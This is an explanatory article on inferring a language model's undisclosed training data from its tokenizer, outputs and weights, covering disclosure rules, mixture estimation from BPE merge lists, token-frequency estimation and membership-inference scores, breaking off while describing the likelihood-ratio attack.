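# Inferring a language model's undisclosed training data from its tokenizer, outputs and weights

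## What the auditor wants to know and what is open to inspection

A large language model is a program that developers train to continue text. They collect a very large corpus, cut it into tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word) and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gives a high probability to each token that comes next. The corpus shapes what the model can do and what it gets wrong, but most companies that release a model or sell access to one keep its corpus secret. Training data inference is the attempt to work out what text went into a model from the parts of it that outsiders can access. The auditor may be a regulator, a researcher or a novelist with a copyright complaint, and does not have a copy of the corpus.

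The quantity that training pushes down is the loss. For a document of $k$ tokens, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log f_\theta(t_i \mid t_0, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $t_i$ after the tokens before it. A token with probability one half adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token with probability one in a hundred adds 4.6. Training on a document tends to lower its loss, and many of the tests for training data start from that fact. The trouble is that an auditor can only measure where the loss ended up, and some text has a low loss anyway because it is easy to predict.

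Training usually runs in stages. Pretraining comes first and teaches the model to predict the next token on a huge, varied corpus. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a mixture richer in selected material, such as code, mathematics or text in the form of instructions. Post-training then turns the model into a product, using demonstrations, human preferences or rewards for success. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that mid-training has no standard definition but typically uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. These differences in size matter to an auditor because "some agent data" can mean very different amounts depending on the stage. For example, one percent of a ten-trillion-token pretraining corpus is 100 billion tokens.

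Developers can release a model's weights and still withhold details of its training data, as OpenAI did with its two gpt-oss models. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the make-up of the pretraining data in one sentence, as text only, with trillions of tokens and "a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". It adds that OpenAI filtered out harmful content and that the models' knowledge stops at June 2024, but it gives no proportions or list of sources. The card also says that OpenAI taught the models to browse the web, run Python and call developer-defined functions during post-training, again without giving amounts. Readers cannot tell from the card whether the pretraining corpus included any agent trajectories, which are records of a model pursuing a task over several steps, with its tool calls and their results.

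OpenAI is not unusual in this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, one of which is the composition of the training data by domain. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

The EU's AI Act has since made a little more public by obliging providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the official template has sections on public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data and synthetic data. Providers report size by ticking a box. OpenAI ticked the top box for text, "More than 10 trillion tokens", in its *Public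 Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and named only one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Anthropic ticked the same box in its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI says it may train on interactions with Codex, its coding agent, which would presumably look a lot like agent trajectories. But its summary gives no percentages and does not mention trajectories.

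In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the advocacy group Open Future objected that the template accepts broad ranges for size and composition instead of requiring precise figures. By December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had listed 80 summaries in its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. The lab also listed 46 models, including gpt-oss, that in its preliminary view need a summary but for which it had found none.

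### Four questions about the same record

Consider a short invented trajectory. The task is to repair a failing test for leap years in a small code repository. The model calls a shell tool with the command `pytest tests/test_dates.py`. The tool returns `1 failed: expected 2024-02-29, got 2024-03-01`. The model's next call is `cat src/dates.py`, to read the file with the fault in it. A real record might run to dozens of calls, and the scaffold, the program that runs the model as an agent and supplies its tools, would put markers around each step. (In the gpt-oss format, for instance, calls to a developer's functions travel in a channel with the name "commentary" and the model's reasoning in one named "analysis".)

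An auditor could ask four different things about this record and the training data:

- **Membership inference:** was this particular record in the training data?
- **Dataset inference:** was the collection it comes from in the training data?
- **Mixture inference:** what share of the corpus consists of agent trajectories? Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, define the task as finding the proportion of each category, given a set of categories that do not overlap and together cover the corpus.
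- **Property inference:** how common is some feature among the records? Huang and colleagues define the answer as $r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i P(x_i, y_i)$, where $P$ equals 1 if a record has the feature and 0 if not. The feature could be "the first test run fails".

These questions can easily have different answers. Suppose a developer buys a collection of 50,000 trajectories averaging 20,000 tokens each, trains on 40,000 of them and keeps 10,000, including the leap-year record, for evaluation. Membership inference should then return "no" for that record, while dataset inference should return "yes" for the collection. The trajectories used for training contain 800 million tokens, or 0.008% of a ten-trillion-token corpus. The property might hold for 70% of the trajectories, and it would still hold for 70% if the developer had bought a hundred times as many. Now suppose a second developer doesn't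 use that collection but trains on a trillion tokens of trajectories produced by its own agents. Even perfect membership and dataset inference would both return "no", although agent data made up a tenth of the model's corpus.

A data source's share of the training data also depends on the unit counted. Hayase and colleagues measure shares in bytes, while Huang and colleagues count records. The choice matters more than usual for trajectories because they are long. If one document in a thousand is a 20,000-token trajectory and the rest average 1,000 tokens, trajectories make up 0.1% of the documents and about 2% of the tokens.

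Membership is also harder to establish when a trajectory quotes public text. The file `src/dates.py` may be on a public code-hosting site, and the developer may have trained on that copy as ordinary code. The model would then have a low loss on the part of the trajectory that quotes the file, even if its training included no trajectories.

*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) argues against estimating the training mixture by running a membership test on many documents and counting the hits. Membership tests work better on some kinds of text than on others, so the errors do not cancel out as more documents are tested, and the estimate is biased towards whichever domain is easiest to detect.

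### Levels of access

Researchers classify access as black-box, gray-box or white-box, but they define these terms differently. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024), gray-box access means that the auditor can obtain loss values. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025), it means knowing part of the training data. Huang and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows the fine-tuning procedure and has similar data. It is therefore safer to describe the auditor's access and knowledge directly.

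| The auditor has | Questions within reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer only | Mixture | The tokenizer's corpus may differ from the model's |
| Generated text | Mixture, property; membership only when the model recites a passage | Prompts and post-training change what the model writes |
| Token probabilities | Membership, dataset | Requires comparison text of the same kind that was certainly not in training |
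| Final weights | All four, with the weights themselves as further evidence | The training stages are blended together |
| Base and final weights | All four, with post-training separate from what came before | Pretraining and mid-training usually remain blended |

The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. Hayase and colleagues point out that even companies with closed models often publish theirs, so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a corpus. The order of the merges therefore records frequencies in that corpus, which may not be the corpus the model was trained on. The gpt-oss tokenizer, for example, extends the one OpenAI used for GPT-4o, an earlier model, with extra tokens for the chat format. Its merges are inherited,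 so they could hardly reflect a decision to add agent data to gpt-oss. The extra tokens do show that OpenAI planned for tool calls, but not how many tool calls the training data contained.

Apart from the tokenizer, each level of access includes the weaker ones. Whoever has the weights can compute token probabilities, and whoever has the probabilities can generate text. The reverse is not true, since a company may sell generated text and withhold the probabilities. To get around this, Maini and colleagues imagine an arbiter, such as a legal authority, that can obtain loss values ordinary customers cannot. The weights also include the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model, which analysts of gpt-oss have searched for traces of its training data.

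For questions about agent data, an auditor would most like to have the base model, released before post-training. If the base model already appears to have learned the format of a tool call, post-training cannot be the reason. The gpt-oss models are available only in post-trained form, so an auditor cannot make this check on them.

### Measures of accuracy

The usual summary of a membership test is its AUC, the chance that the test scores a random member above a random non-member. If three members score 9, 7 and 4 and two non-members score 6 and 3, the member scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

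An AUC averages over easy and hard cases, so it is not enough to support an accusation. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* for reporting the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% or less. The auditor sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags at most one non-member in 1,000, then counts how many members it catches. If it catches 20 out of 1,000 members, the true positive rate is 2% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

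Even this can make a test look better than it is. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that members are usually rare among the documents an auditor might check. If 1,000 of a million candidates are members, the same test flags 20 members and 999 non-members, so about 98% of the documents it flags are non-members.

Estimates of a mixture need a different measure. Suppose the truth is 70% web text, 20% code and 10% trajectories, and the estimate is 60%, 25% and 15%. The mean absolute error is the average difference per category, (10 + 5 + 5) / 3, or about 6.7 percentage points. Overlap accuracy, the main measure in Luo and colleagues' work, is one minus half the sum of the differences, here 1 − 0.20/2 = 90%. With $K$ categories, the mean absolute error equals $2(1 - \text{overlap})/K$, so the same overlap gives a lower error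 when there are more categories. With 87 categories, the error cannot exceed 2.3 points, however bad the estimate.

Overlap accuracy can be high even when an estimate completely misses a small category, such as agent data. If trajectories make up 2% of a corpus and the estimate puts them at zero, giving their share to code, the overlap accuracy is still 98%. An auditor who cares about one small category has to look at the error for that category.

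Dataset inference produces a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the collection had not been in the training data. Suppose an auditor pairs 100 records from a suspect collection with 100 comparable unused ones, and the model has a lower loss on the suspect record in 60 of the pairs. Coin flips would produce 60 or more about 2.8% of the time, so p = 0.028. The probability that the developer did not use the collection can differ from 2.8%, because it also depends on how likely the use was before the test. The calculation also assumes that the two sets differ only in their use in training. If the suspect records are older or more plainly written, that difference alone may explain a small p-value.

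### Exposure, memorization and capability

Exposure means that some text was in the training data. Memorization means that the model can reproduce the text, or gives it a higher probability than similar text it never trained on. Capability means that the model can do the kind of task the text is about. Auditors want to establish exposure, but they can nearly always measure only memorization or capability.

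Training on a text often leaves no detectable memorization of it. Developers commonly make a single pass over trillions of tokens, and Maini and colleagues found that a leading membership test did about as well as chance on Wikipedia text when the training and non-training samples came from the same period. Anthropic tells the public that its models do not store text like a database, which is fair as a general description, although researchers have extracted individual training passages from language models. Huang and colleagues add that such passages are typically not representative of the training data as a whole, so an auditor who tallied them by category would get a skewed estimate of the mixture.

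A model can also train on a kind of data without gaining the corresponding capability. Liu and colleagues trained a model of one billion parameters on web text, switched part of the mixture to specialized data midway, and then fine-tuned it on various tasks. With 20% code in the mixture, the loss on a Python task after fine-tuning fell from 2.174 to 1.888. With 5% instruction data, the loss on a set of general instructions and answers stayed at 3.316. The model and the share of instruction data were both small, but an auditor who tested the model's ability to follow instructions would probably have missed that it had trained on instruction data.

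Inferring exposure from capability is no safer. The gpt-oss models are good at using tools, which they learned in post-training, according to the model card. Part of that post-training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A model that learns tool use this way generates its own trajectories during training, possibly millions of them, and none come from a corpus collected beforehand. A developer could therefore truthfully state that its pretraining corpus contained no agent trajectories, even if the model had trained on many.

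## Estimating corpus proportions from a tokenizer

For many closed models, the tokenizer is the only component that an auditor can download. Under good conditions, the auditor can use it to estimate the proportions of a data mixture to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. However, these estimates describe the text the developer used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the model's training data. A developer can keep the same tokenizer for several generations of models while changing everything else.

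### How BPE learns its merges

To build a BPE tokenizer, a developer first splits a large sample of text into words, a step called pretokenization. Tokens can't cross the boundaries between words, so a tokenizer that splits on spaces will never have a single token for "it is". The training program then breaks each word into bytes, and the 256 possible bytes form the starting vocabulary.

The program then counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, replaces the most frequent pair with a new token throughout the text, and counts again. If `t` and `h` are the most frequent pair, they become `th`. A later merge may join `th` and `e` into `the`. Each merge also changes the counts of other pairs. Once `th` is a token, the pair `h` and `e` becomes much rarer, because the `h` in "the" is now part of `th`. The program stops when the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose, and the result is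 an ordered list of merges.

Each merge in that list shows that, at that point in training, the merged pair was at least as frequent as every other pair in the text. For instance, the 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break. Hayase and colleagues point out that this merge would be unlikely to appear so early unless the sample contained a lot of code, since semicolons often end lines in code but rarely in prose.

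A small invented example shows how such comparisons pin down a mixture. Suppose a corpus contains only English and Python, and Python's share is $p$. In every thousand pairs, English has 30 of `th` and 2 double spaces. Python has 6 of `th` and 50 double spaces, because programmers use spaces to indent their code. If the tokenizer's first merge is the double space, then

$$2(1-p) + 50p \;\ge\; 30(1-p) + 6p,$$

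which gives $p \ge 28/72$, or about 39%. After that merge a new pair becomes possible, made of two double spaces side by side. This four-space pair occurs once per thousand in English and 24 times in Python. If the second merge is nevertheless `th`, then

$$30(1-p) + 6p \;\ge\; 1(1-p) + 24p,$$

and $p \le 29/47$, or about 62%. So two merges have already narrowed Python's share to between 39% and 62%. If `th` had come before the double space, the share would have been at most 39%, although the vocabulary would contain the same two tokens. The order carries information that the bare set of tokens does not.

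### The linear program

Hayase and colleagues apply the same reasoning to thousands of merges at once. The auditor lists $n$ categories of text and collects a sample of each, then applies the tokenizer's merges to the samples one at a time. Let $f_i(q, t)$ be the frequency of pair $q$ in category $i$ just before merge $t$, adjusted for the size of the sample, and let $m_t$ be the pair that the tokenizer actually merged. If $\alpha_i$ is the unknown share of category $i$, then for every other pair $q$

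$$\sum_i \alpha_i \left[ f_i(m_t, t) - f_i(q, t) \right] \ge 0.$$

The shares cannot be negative and must add up to one. All of these conditions are linear in the shares, so standard software can search for values that satisfy them.

In practice there may be no such shares, because the auditor's samples are not the developer's text. Suppose that a later merge in the example, counted on the auditor's samples, implies that Python's share is at most 35%. That contradicts the minimum of 39%. To deal with such conflicts, the program adds slack variables, which measure how far each inequality falls short:

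$$\sum_i \alpha_i \left[ f_i(m_t, t) - f_i(q, t) \right] + s_t + u_q \ge 0.$$

The program then finds the shares that minimize the total slack, $\sum_t s_t + \sum_q u_q$. At a share of 35%, the double space would occur 18.8 times per thousand pairs and `th` 21.6 times, so the first merge would need a slack of 2.8. The solution can include that slack if changing the share to reduce it would add more slack elsewhere. The program uses two kinds of slack because the auditor's sample can mislead in two ways. A large $s_t$ suggests that the merged pair was more common in the developer's text than in the auditor's, and a large $u_q$ suggests that pair $q$ is too common in the auditor's.

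The full program would have tens of billions of inequalities. Hayase and colleagues avoid most of them by starting from equal shares, finding the inequalities this guess violates, solving the program with only those, and repeating until the solution violates none. Easy cases took a few minutes and commercial tokenizers up to a day.

A developer who wanted to prevent such estimates might try to withhold the merge list, but would also have to scramble the token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens inside the model. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a language model can run without the list and that the vocabulary alone is harder to exploit. But token IDs normally follow the order in which BPE created the tokens, and Hayase and colleagues note that anyone with the vocabulary in that order can rebuild the merges.

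### How accurate it is when the answer is known

To test the method, Hayase and colleagues trained 100 tokenizers for each setting, each on 10 GB of text in a mixture they had chosen. They compared the method with two simpler ones. The first uses encoding efficiency, assuming that a tokenizer fits more bytes into each token for the kinds of text most common in its training data. The second assigns each token in the vocabulary to the category where it is most common, then counts the tokens in each category.

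They report the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, so each decrease of 1 means the mean squared error is ten times smaller. The table gives their results for mixtures of five categories. The figures in brackets are the square root of the mean squared error, which gives a typical error per category in percentage points.

| Method | Natural languages | Programming languages | English domains |
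|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | −1.39 (20) | −1.39 (20) | −1.39 (20) |
| Encoding efficiency | −2.02 (10) | −2.54 (5) | −1.69 (14) |
| Token counting | −2.12 (9) | −1.92 (11) | −1.64 (15) |
| Linear program | −7.30 (0.02) | −6.46 (0.06) | −3.74 (1.3) |

The results for natural languages hardly changed with 112 languages instead of five. The method did worst on the English domains (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code) because they largely share a vocabulary. "The" is common in all kinds of prose, so the method has to rely on small differences in frequency. Its error of 1.3 points was still far lower than that of either alternative.

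These conditions are close to ideal, though, because the auditor's samples came from the same sources as the tokenizer's text. Hayase and colleagues also ran a harder test with ten languages, in which they trained the tokenizers on web pages but counted pairs on Wikipedia. The logarithm of the error rose from −7.66 to −3.53, or from about 0.015 to 1.7 in percentage points. That is still much better than guessing, which gives an error of about 12 points. More data normally improves the estimates, but here it helped only up to a point and then made them worse.

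They also tested what happens when the auditor overlooks part of the corpus. For the mixtures of 112 languages, they withheld between one and 50 languages from the solver and measured the error on the rest. The estimates got worse as the missing share grew but remained much better than guessing. This is only mildly reassuring for an auditor interested in agent data, because the program has no category for "something else". If the corpus contained trajectories and the auditor had no sample of them, the program would assign their share to other categories, presumably mostly to code.

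Estimates were less accurate for tokenizers that start BPE from characters instead of bytes, as Meta's LLaMA and Google's Gemma tokenizers do. With ten languages, the logarithm of the error was −4.09 for character-level tokenizers and −7.65 for byte-level ones. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the estimates are worse for languages with many characters, because their merges come later in the list and the program in that test used only the first 3,000.

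### What it found in commercial tokenizers

In 2024 Hayase and colleagues applied the method to ten tokenizers released by companies, using 111 languages, code and four domains of English. The models are now old, but the estimates are a useful record of how corpora changed. The table gives some of these estimates as percentages of bytes. Web and books refer to English text, and the remainder is academic papers and Wikipedia.

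| Tokenizer | Web | Books | Code | Non-English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 83.6 | 15.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.3 | 6.8 | 62.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20.7 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 39.0 |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 12.7 | 17.4 | 57.5 | 3.7 |
| LLaMA | 11.3 | 23.1 | 19.2 | 31.7 |
| Mistral NeMo | 17.1 | 9.6 | 18.3 | 46.6 |

Much of this agrees with what the developers had disclosed. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's corpus to English, and the estimate is 99% English. Meta had listed the languages in LLaMA's Wikipedia data, all of which use the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet, and the method found essentially no Chinese, Arabic or Hindi. The jump in code from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 also fits, since the first model in the GPT-3.5 family was a code model.

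The figures for books are harder to accept. The estimates put books at 7% or more of every tokenizer's corpus, including GPT-2's, which OpenAI assembled from web pages linked on Reddit. OpenAI found some books in that corpus, and developers may like to train tokenizers on books because books use more standard vocabulary. But the method may also be mistaking well-edited web prose for books, and a test on five clean, separately collected domains can't rule that out.

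### Estimating the frequency of a single token

The linear program gives shares for whole categories. A second line of work tries to estimate how common an individual token was from its ID alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced PoCTrace for this in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*. They had noticed that nearly half of the longer Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary came from pornography, gambling sites and similar material, and they wanted to know how much of the corpus was made up of such material.

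PoCTrace relies on Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so tokens should lie near a falling straight line on a plot of log frequency against log ID. The method trains a tokenizer on a public corpus, fits a line to the points and uses it to estimate a token's unknown frequency from its ID. On mC4, a public multilingual corpus, it estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, when the true share was 2.14%. It also gives a range for each token's frequency. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the range on one public corpus and tested it on another, it contained the true frequency at least 96% of the time, except on Dolma, where it did so between 60% and 69% of the time.

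PoCTrace estimated that pages related to one Japanese adult-film actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. When the researchers mixed such pages into the Pile, a public corpus, at 0.5%, the actress's name became token number 181,497, close to its position of 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary. This makes the estimate plausible, but the Pile is mostly English, so the experiment better supports a share of 0.5% of the whole corpus than 0.5% of its Chinese text.

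Zhang and colleagues also say that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese greeting, but this looks doubtful. The two tokens have almost the same ID, so the line gives them almost the same frequency. Most of the difference seems to come from the formula's weighting by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

One line is a crude guide in any case, because tokens with similar IDs can have very different frequencies. The token `th` gets a low ID because the pair was common early in training, but later merges such as `the` absorb many of its occurrences. A method from August 2026, Quantile-Guided Density Estimation (QGDE), tries to account for this spread. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, fit several lines instead of one, each with a different fraction of the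 known tokens below it. For a token with ID $t_i$, line $\tau$ gives a candidate value for the log of its share, and the estimate is a weighted average:

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_{\tau} w_{i,\tau}\,(a_\tau + b_\tau \log t_i).$$

The weight $w_{i,\tau}$ is larger when many known tokens with similar IDs lie close to that candidate. Suppose three lines give one, two and four occurrences per million tokens, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Averaging the logarithms with these weights gives an estimate of about 2.1 per million. The estimate does not depend on the token's spelling, so two tokens with neighbouring IDs get nearly the same estimate even if one is a Thai word and the other a piece of Python.

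In the best setting the mean relative error was 3.00%, but this is probably the error in the log of a token's share of the corpus, which is how the paper describes its measure in a check on the tokenizer of Pythia, an open model. If so, a 3% error for a token that makes up one in 100,000 of the corpus means the estimated share is off by a factor of about 1.4. That is still useful, because token frequencies range over several orders of magnitude.

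QGDE does worse when the known text is unlike the hidden text. When the lines were fitted on code alone and tested on a mixture of web pages, books, code and mathematics, the error averaged 24% across the versions tried, and was still 9% with the largest number of lines. Fitting them on a varied set of known corpora reduced the error to about 4.5%. On released tokenizers whose corpora are public, the errors were 4.9% for Pythia and 5.7% to 5.8% for SmolLM, a small open model. The method is unsuitable for tokenizers that developers have assembled from separate parts, because their IDs don't follow a single order of frequency.

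QGDE estimates the mixture by adding up its estimates for individual tokens. It divides each token's share among the categories in proportion to how often the token occurs in each. Its error was about 3% for four languages and 5% for four domains, while the linear program had errors of 9% and 15% on the same tokenizers. The linear program's errors seem to conflict with the near-perfect results above. One likely reason is that the known and hidden text came from different datasets, as in Hayase and colleagues' test with Wikipedia. The test may also have favoured QGDE, because the true mixture had equal parts of each category, and dividing up shared tokens by their counts in balanced samples pushes an estimate towards equal parts. QGDE's advantage was smaller on SmolLM, whose corpus was 87% educational web pages, 11% synthetic text and under 2% Python. Its error there was about 6%, against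 9% for the linear program.

### Testing for a particular dataset

A tokenizer can also provide evidence that its corpus included a particular dataset, but this evidence comes from strings that were barely frequent enough to become tokens. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to test whether a given dataset was in a tokenizer's corpus. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) then explained why this is possible. Suppose a string needs 1,000 occurrences to become a token. If it occurs 700 times in the rest of the corpus and 400 times in the dataset, it becomes a token only if the developer used the dataset. A string that occurs 50,000 times elsewhere becomes a token in either case, so its presence in the vocabulary is not evidence that the dataset was used.

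Their test therefore measures how much of a dataset consists of rare tokens. To identify these tokens, the auditor trains 8 to 20 tokenizers on similar text and checks how many of them learned each token. In an experiment with 4,133 websites, half of them in the corpus, the AUC rose from 0.75 for a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens to 0.875 for one of 200,000, about the size of GPT-4o's. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test with the larger vocabulary identified 37% of the sites in the corpus. Merge order, which is very informative about proportions, added almost nothing here.

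Such a test might detect a collection of agent trajectories, because tool names and a scaffold's fixed phrases recur thousands of times in it and are rare elsewhere. However, the experiment's corpus contained only about 2,000 sites. A commercial developer uses far more sources, so fewer strings from each one pass the threshold.

### Where the tokenizer's corpus and the model's differ

All of these methods estimate the makeup of the tokenizer's training data. Developers have reason to make it resemble the model's training data, because a tokenizer trained on a different kind of text needs more tokens to encode the same data. But in at least three well-known cases, an auditor who assumed that the two matched would have been wrong.

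LLaMA shows the clearest gap between the tokenizer estimates and the model's training data, because Meta published the data mixture. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists books as 4.5% of the training data, but the tokenizer estimate is 23.1%. Code is also 4.5% of the training data, but its estimate is 19.2%. Web pages from two large crawls make up 82% of the training data, but the estimate for English web text is 11.3%. Some of this could be error, since LLaMA's tokenizer is character-based and the estimates for books look suspicious in general. But typical errors in the controlled tests were around one or two points, and these gaps are about 15 to 70 points. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different distribution with more books, which seems the best explanation.

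Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by taking the 100,000 merges of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and adding 27,744 of its own. Running the linear program on the start of the merge list would estimate the makeup of OpenAI's corpus, which was 63% code, rather than Meta's. Hayase and colleagues therefore analysed only Meta's additions, for which they estimated 48.5% non-English text and 30.2% code. Even these estimates are a poor guide to the model's pretraining data. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), the pretraining mixture of Llama 3.1 was about 8% multilingual text and 17% code. The high non-English share in the additions is not surprising, because Meta added them to handle other languages better.

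The third case is gpt-oss, which reuses GPT-4o's merges unchanged, according to docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.2.0* (2026), the release notes for an independent version of OpenAI's tokenizer software. The linear program would therefore return the same estimates for both models, of 39.0% non-English text and 32.8% code. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the model's training data as "mostly English". That doesn't strictly contradict an estimate of 39% for other languages, but any agreement or disagreement would be a coincidence. OpenAI has also used the same vocabulary for o1, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which presumably did not all have the same training data.

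### Data added after the tokenizer

A developer must choose a tokenizer before pretraining starts, because the model learns to predict that tokenizer's tokens. Text collected later can't change the merges. OpenAI had released the GPT-4o tokenizer by May 2024, more than a year before gpt-oss, so gpt-oss's merges would be the same whether it trained on no agent trajectories or on a trillion tokens of them. Trajectories that a model produces during its own reinforcement learning can't affect the merges either, because the model needs a tokenizer to produce them.

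An auditor has a better chance when a developer trains a new tokenizer after collecting many trajectories from earlier models. The auditor could then add trajectories as a separate category. None of the experiments described above did this, and it would probably be difficult. Trajectories consist largely of code, program output and ordinary English, so their pair frequencies overlap with those of other categories, much as the English domains overlap with each other. An error of 1.3 points, which is typical for those domains, could hide a share of 1%. Scaffolds use different formats, so the auditor's samples may not resemble the developer's. The developer may also have left trajectories out of the tokenizer's sample even if the model trained on them.

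If the estimate for trajectories were high, say 10%, it would be worth taking seriously as evidence about the developer's plans, but not as a measurement of the model's corpus. A low estimate would mean little. Special tokens for tool calls can be more recent than the merges, because a developer can add them to an old vocabulary. The embeddings of rare tokens can also be more recent, because training changes them, but an auditor needs access to the weights to inspect them.

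## Testing whether one document was in the training data

An auditor can at best learn from a tokenizer that a large collection helped shape its vocabulary. To test for a single document, such as a chapter of a novel, the auditor has to query the model itself. Researchers have devised many tests for this, and several seemed to work well on language models at first. Under fairer conditions, the best tests do only moderately better than guessing on most kinds of text.

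### The membership game

Carlini and colleagues define membership inference as a game between a challenger and an adversary. The challenger draws a random training set from a source of documents, trains a model on it and flips a coin. If the coin lands heads, the adversary receives a random document from the training set. If it lands tails, the adversary receives a document from the same source that is not in the training set. The adversary can query the model and draw more documents from the source, and then guesses how the coin landed.

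Because the member and the non-member document come from the same source, an adversary who ignores the model will be right half the time, and any better accuracy must come from the model. Real audits rarely meet this condition. The developer chose the training documents, usually without setting aside a random sample for outsiders, so the auditor has to find non-members elsewhere. These may differ from the members in ways unrelated to training.

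### Scores for a single document

Most tests compute a score and guess "member" if it passes a threshold. The simplest score is the loss, averaged over the document's tokens. Suppose a model gives the tokens of a five-token document probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.02. Their losses are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69, 1.61 and 3.91, and the average is 1.31. That number means little on its own, since some documents, such as a standard software licence, have a low loss whether or not the model trained on that copy.

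Carlini and colleagues showed how poorly a low loss can identify an image classifier's training data. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were in the training data. Of the 1% with the highest loss, none were. A low loss was therefore no evidence that an image had been used in training, which is what an accuser needs to show, although a high loss was good evidence that it hadn't.

Other scores try to correct for how predictable the text is. One subtracts the loss under a reference model:

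$$s_{\text{ref}}(x) = \mathcal{L}(x;\theta) - \mathcal{L}(x;\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

If the reference model's average loss on the five tokens is 1.60, the score is −0.29, and a lower score suggests membership. The ideal reference model has trained on the same kind of text but not on this document. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that such a model is hard to get, because developers collect their data from the same web, so their corpora overlap. A correction known as Zlib needs no reference model and instead divides the loss by the document's size after ordinary file compression.

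Min-K% looks only at the tokens that the model found least likely. If $M_k$ is the set of the $k$% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, the score is

$$s_{\text{min-}k}(x) = \frac{1}{|M_k|}\sum_{i \in M_k} -\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i}).$$

With $k = 40$, the example's score is the average of 1.61 and 3.91, or 2.76. The idea is that an unseen document usually contains a few very surprising words, while training tends to make them less surprising. Min-K%++ also adjusts for how uncertain the model was at each position:

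$$z_i = \frac{\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i}) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability across the vocabulary at that position, and the final score is the average of the lowest $k$% of the $z_i$. For example, a token with a probability of 0.02 has a log-probability of −3.91. If many words were about equally likely, with a mean of −4.0 and a standard deviation of 1, then $z_i$ is about 0.1 and the token is unremarkable. If the model was nearly certain of another word, with a mean of −0.5 and the same standard deviation, then $z_i$ is about −3.4.

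All of these need token probabilities. For models that return only text, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, give the model the start of a document, sample several continuations $o$ and compare each with the real ending $y$:

$$\text{Cov}_L(o, y) = \frac{\text{words of } y \text{ in a run of at least } L \text{ words that also occurs in } o}{\text{words in } y}.$$

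If the real ending has 20 words and a continuation reproduces one run of six and another of four, coverage is 50% with $L = 4$ and 30% with $L = 5$. The test then takes the maximum or the average over the samples. One reason to use the maximum is that a model will rarely reproduce a long passage by accident.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

None of these corrections answers the question the auditor really has, which is how low the loss on this document would be if the model had not trained on it. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced, estimates this directly by training more models:

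1. Collect a large pool of documents, including the one in question.
2. Train many reference models, each on a random half of the pool, so that about half of them train on the document.
3. Measure the document's loss under every reference model.
4. Fit one bell curve to the losses from models that trained on the document and another to the losses from models that did not.
5. Measure the document's loss $\ell$ under the audited model and compute the ratio of the two curves at that point:

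$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(\ell)}{p_{\text{out}}(\ell)}.$$

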